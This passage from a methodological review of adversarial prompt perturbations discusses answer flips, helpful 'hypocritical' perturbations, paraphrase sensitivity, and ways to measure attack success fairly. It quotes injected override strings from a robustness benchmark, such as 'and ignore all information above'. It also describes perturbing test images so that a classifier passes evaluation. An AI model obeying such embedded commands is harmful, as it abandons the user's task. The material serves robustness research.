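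Suppose a model with these rates starts at 60% accuracy. It loses 0.60 × 5.0 = 3.0 points when right answers become wrong. Wrong answers that change make up 0.40 × 13.2 = 5.3% of all answers, and if half of them become right, the model gains 2.6 points. Accuracy falls by only 0.4 points, although 5.6% of all answers switch between right and wrong. With a starting accuracy below about 57%, the same rates would raise accuracy.

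An irrelevant suffix could raise accuracy in this way without improving the model's judgement, because it would mostly change uncertain answers, many of which are wrong. Dutta and colleagues did not test prompts, so this is an extrapolation. The explanation also seems to work only for mild disturbances. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026), a study of models converted to run on users' own devices, found that the margin helps locate flips only where the conversion preserves accuracy.

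Whether flips matter depends on what the model is for. A compressed model should behave like the original, so any departure counts against it. A model given a perturbed prompt doesn't need to preserve its wrong answers. But many flips can be a warning sign even if accuracy is stable. In the compression study, models with many flips did significantly worse on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded.

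Two studies from November 2026 suggest better ways to report flips. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* reports the flip rate with the change in accuracy, each with a 95% confidence interval. It treats accuracy as equivalent only if the whole interval for the change lies within one percentage point of zero.

*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests how small a decision-making model can be before its answers change, measures a noise floor by rerunning the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently and counting how many answers flip. The equivalent in a study of attacks would be to run the clean prompt twice. If model B changed 20 of its 100 answers between two clean runs, its 22 flips under the suffix would be weak evidence that the suffix had any effect.

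### Perturbations built to help

Researchers have also searched for perturbations that raise accuracy. An attack changes the input to increase the loss, and the same method can decrease it:

min over δ in C of L[f(x + δ), y]

Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, used this to make objects easier for image classifiers to recognise. They optimised a patch for each class in ImageNet and pasted the patch for the correct class onto the test images. Patches a twentieth the size of the image raised accuracy by 26.3% on ordinary images. On images corrupted in 15 ways, accuracy rose by 31.7 points on average, although the researchers had not used these corruptions to create the patches.

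Printed patches also improved recognition of real objects. A classifier recognised a toy racing car in 22% of photographed poses without a patch and 83% with one. For a miniature plane, the figure rose from 67% to 83%. In the ImageNet tests, accuracy kept rising as the patches grew, whereas a successful attack should lower it.

Each patch reveals the correct label of the image it is on. The "tiger" patch appears only on pictures of tigers, so the classifier can recognise the patch instead of the animal, much as classifiers exploited leaked labels in adversarial training. Such patches can help a drone find its landing pad, but the higher accuracy they produce does not show that the classifier has become better at recognising unmarked objects.

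*With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) studies how someone could use helpful perturbations to deceive. For example, someone could subtly alter the images a company uses to test a classifier before deployment, so that the classifier labels them correctly. Tao and colleagues call these images hypocritical examples. They changed each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

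Helpful perturbations raised the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 94.4% to 100% on CIFAR-10. After training on data with 90% noisy labels, the same network scored 9.8%, about as well as random guessing, and the perturbations raised that to 100% too. The table shows the accuracy of two other kinds of network, in per cent.

| Network | Clean images | Harmful perturbation | Helpful perturbation |
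|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, good training data | 95.41 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| WideResNet, random labels | 10.21 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| WideResNet, untrained | 10.06 | 0.34 | 40.64 |
| Multilayer perceptron, untrained | 8.56 | 0.00 | 99.56 |

The perceptron, a simple network, scored almost 100% without any training. High accuracy under a perturbation is therefore not evidence of a model's ability if whoever chose the perturbation knew the correct labels.

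Tao and colleagues define adversarial risk, R(adv), as the share of items that some allowed perturbation makes the model get wrong. Hypocritical risk, R(hyp), is the share that some allowed perturbation makes it get right. Accuracy under any particular perturbation δ must therefore satisfy

1 − R(adv) ≤ A(δ) ≤ R(hyp)

For the well-trained WideResNet, this range runs from 0% to 100%. A single perturbed score is one point in the range, and which point depends on the choice of perturbation. The width of the range measures sensitivity better because it covers changes in both directions.

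A suffix shared by a whole dataset has a much narrower range of possible scores because it cannot encode the answer to each item. But a researcher could still inflate a score by trying 50 suffixes on a labelled test set and reporting only the best.

### Whether the clean prompt is a fair baseline

A gain might also reflect the prompt more than the model. The model may already have been able to answer, but the clean prompt failed to bring out that ability and the perturbation happened to compensate. Negative PDRs would then indicate a poor clean instruction, not a lack of robustness in the model. In the experiments with random documents, most of the gains that researchers retested disappeared once they had fixed the prompt, which supports this explanation.

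Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, point out that PromptBench treats the original instruction as the gold standard. To test how much results depend on wording, they had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks. After a manual check, they had about 240 valid paraphrases per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. They tested up to 16 models with each paraphrase on 100 items.

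Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered Flan-T5-large's performance by 28% on average but raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. Neither word is inherently the clean version. If a researcher had started with "lacks" and changed it to "excludes", the edit would have seemed to help Flan-T5-large and harm Flan-T5-XL.

Comparisons between models also depended on the wording. One model ranked first on a task with one paraphrase and ninth with another. On 15 of the 25 tasks, at least one pair of paraphrases produced mostly opposite model rankings.

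A model can also do unusually well with the original instruction. On seven of ten language tasks, Alpaca-13B's score with the original instruction was more than one standard deviation above its average over the paraphrases. An attack that only lowered its score to that average would have looked successful.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend testing many prompts and choosing a summary score that suits the purpose. Developers who want a generally robust model can use the average across prompts, and those building a product around a single instruction can use the score on the best prompt.

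A set of harmless paraphrases also helps in judging gains. If accuracy on the paraphrases ranges from 55% to 70%, ordinary variation in wording could explain why a suffix raises accuracy from 60% to 65%. A rise to 80% probably has another cause, such as extra computation or a change in answer format.

However, the best of many prompts can score well by chance. Suppose 240 prompts all have a true accuracy of 80% and each is scored on its own random sample of 100 items. The standard deviation of a score would be four points, so the best prompt should score about 91%. If the prompts shared the same items, their scores would vary together and the effect would be smaller. Choosing the prompt on one set of items and scoring it on another avoids the problem.

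A poor clean prompt may explain the gains, but it does not explain the lost answers. In the example, model B answered 92 questions correctly with at least one of the two prompts but only 70 with both. The 92 suggests that neither prompt brought out everything the model could do, although guessing also inflates this number. On yes-or-no questions, two independent random guesses include the right answer 75% of the time. The 22 questions that model B answered correctly with only one prompt remain a problem for users, who cannot tell in advance which prompt will work.

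### Gains in two studies from 2026

Yang and colleagues still use the CheckList and StressTest attacks and report the gains but do not discuss them. They propose a training method, CoIPO, that teaches a model to make similar predictions with clean and noisy versions of a prompt. Their benchmark, adapted from PromptBench, has eight instructions for each of five datasets.

The strings can now appear in the middle of an instruction as well as at the end. StressTest now includes commands that conflict with the task, such as "and just reply OK" and "and ignore all information above". A model that obeys them loses accuracy because it followed an instruction, so the score no longer isolates the effect of irrelevant text.

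The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B, in per cent, before any robustness training. Bold marks a rise.

| Dataset | Clean | CheckList | StressTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.29 | 81.58 | 82.75 |
| MRPC | 61.16 | **64.83** | 52.17 |
| QNLI | 71.92 | 65.17 | 69.12 |
| QQP | 70.67 | **74.21** | 64.12 |
| SST-2 | 89.21 | **90.25** | 82.50 |
| Average | 75.25 | 75.21 | 70.13 |

The average drop under CheckList is only 0.04 points, but accuracy on individual datasets rose or fell by an average of 3.3 points. With 300 test items and eight instructions, each dataset would have 2,400 answers, and the percentages fit that number. On that count, the model gained a net 198 correct answers on three datasets and lost a net 203 on the other two. Anyone who saw only the average would conclude that the random strings had almost no effect.

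Yang and colleagues tested four versions each of Qwen2.5-7B and a Llama-based model: one untrained and three trained in different ways. The two attacks, CheckList and StressTest, raised accuracy in 17 of 80 combinations of model version, attack and dataset. Eleven gains were for Qwen under CheckList, and the other six were for the Llama-based model under StressTest. These comparisons are not independent, because the versions share a starting model and both attacks share a clean score. Still, the results contradict the assumption in the paper's analysis that accuracy never rises as the number of edited characters grows.

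Four of the six gains for the Llama-based model were on QNLI, where the clean instructions may be faulty. The instructions printed in the paper give the possible answers as "entailment" and "not_equivalent". The second label is for paraphrase tasks, and QNLI prompts normally use "not_entailment". If the scoring used the normal label, a string that made the model follow the instructions less closely could have raised its accuracy. But this can't be a general rule, because untrained Qwen received the same instructions and lost accuracy on QNLI under both attacks.

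The other study, *Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), compares perturbations to different parts of a prompt, such as the role it assigns or the format it requests. It uses PromptRobust only as a baseline and does not report results for PromptRobust's suffixes separately from its other attacks.

The study's scoring method hides gains in accuracy. Zheng and colleagues define attack success rate as the number of successful attacks divided by all items. On classification tasks, they count any output without the correct answer as a success, so questions the model would have got wrong anyway appear to count too. In the earlier example, both models would have an attack success rate of 18% with the suffix, although they would get 20% of questions wrong with the clean prompt. Readers can see a gain only by comparing the attack success rate with the clean error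 rate, which the main results do not give.

In a control group that left the meaningful parts of the prompt unchanged, success rates were mostly above 40%. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the control rates ranged from 43.0% to 52.5% before filtering for the most disruptive perturbations. The best PromptRobust attack reached 44.37% on the same questions, so the attack itself may have caused few errors.

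Some perturbations had lower success rates than the control. For Claude 3.7 on the medical questions, all five ways of changing the role did, again before filtering. Changing the role may have helped the model, or the differences may be noise. Counts of gained and lost answers would help show which explanation is right.

### Controls and counts

Researchers can test whether an attack's choice of perturbation matters by comparing the attack with a random perturbation of the same size and position. *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu et al., 2026) makes this comparison for HotFlip, an attack that replaces tokens. HotFlip uses gradients to find 50 promising replacements at each position, tries them, and keeps the original token if none increases the model's loss. For every token HotFlip replaced, the control put a random token in the same position.

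With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the average loss for GPT-2 rose from 3.92 to 5.38 under the attack and to 4.81 under the control, which replaced tokens at random. Random replacement therefore produced about 60% of the increase, and choosing the tokens well produced the rest. The attack did more damage than the control in all 24 comparisons, which covered six small models, two replacement rates and two measures (loss and the change in generated text). Neither measure is accuracy, so the results do not show how many correct answers a model would gain or lose.

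For a suffix attack, the matching control would be several suffixes drawn at random from the set the attack searches. If both the chosen suffix and the random ones raise accuracy, the search did not cause the gain. Neutral text of the same length, as proposed above for the tautologies, would then show whether the wording matters. Length should be matched in tokens, since strings with the same number of characters can have different numbers of tokens.

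Researchers should also check that an attack has not changed the correct label. Gupta and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it turned a correct prediction into a wrong one, left the correct label unchanged, and escaped a detector trained to spot altered text. By this standard, TextFooler's success rate against GPT2-XL on MNLI fell from 94.9% to 6%. Part of the fall is explained by the detector, which had been trained on TextFooler's own outputs. But the attacks also often changed the correct label, about 40% of the time on average for three of the five. GPT-4 judged the labels, with an estimated error rate of 10% to 20%.

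Apparent gains need the same check. Suppose the correct label for an item is "neutral" and the model answers "entailment". If an edit changes the correct label to "contradiction" and the model then answers "neutral", the score counts this as a gain, although the model is still wrong.

The comparison must also use the same items before and after the perturbation. The best model that Gupta and colleagues tested on one part of HANS scored 98.9% there, 6.8 points above its accuracy on ordinary items. The HANS items are not altered copies of the ordinary ones, so the higher score may only mean that this part of HANS was easier for that model.

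The scoring rule can also raise measured accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues required an exact match on some benchmarks, so a correct answer with an added explanation counted as wrong. For classification tasks, Zheng and colleagues accepted any output that contained the correct answer. A suffix that made replies longer could therefore lower accuracy under the first rule and raise it under the second, without making the model better or worse at the task.

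Counting unreadable answers separately reveals some of these effects. In this invented example with 100 items, each row shows what happened to one group of clean answers after the perturbation.

| Clean answer | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Unreadable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (60) | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong (20) | 2 | 18 | 0 |
| Unreadable (20) | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Accuracy rises from 60% to 69%, and the attack success rate is 5%. But on the 80 items with readable answers both before and after the perturbation, the number of correct answers falls from 60 to 59. The whole gain comes from items where the model gave no readable answer before it.
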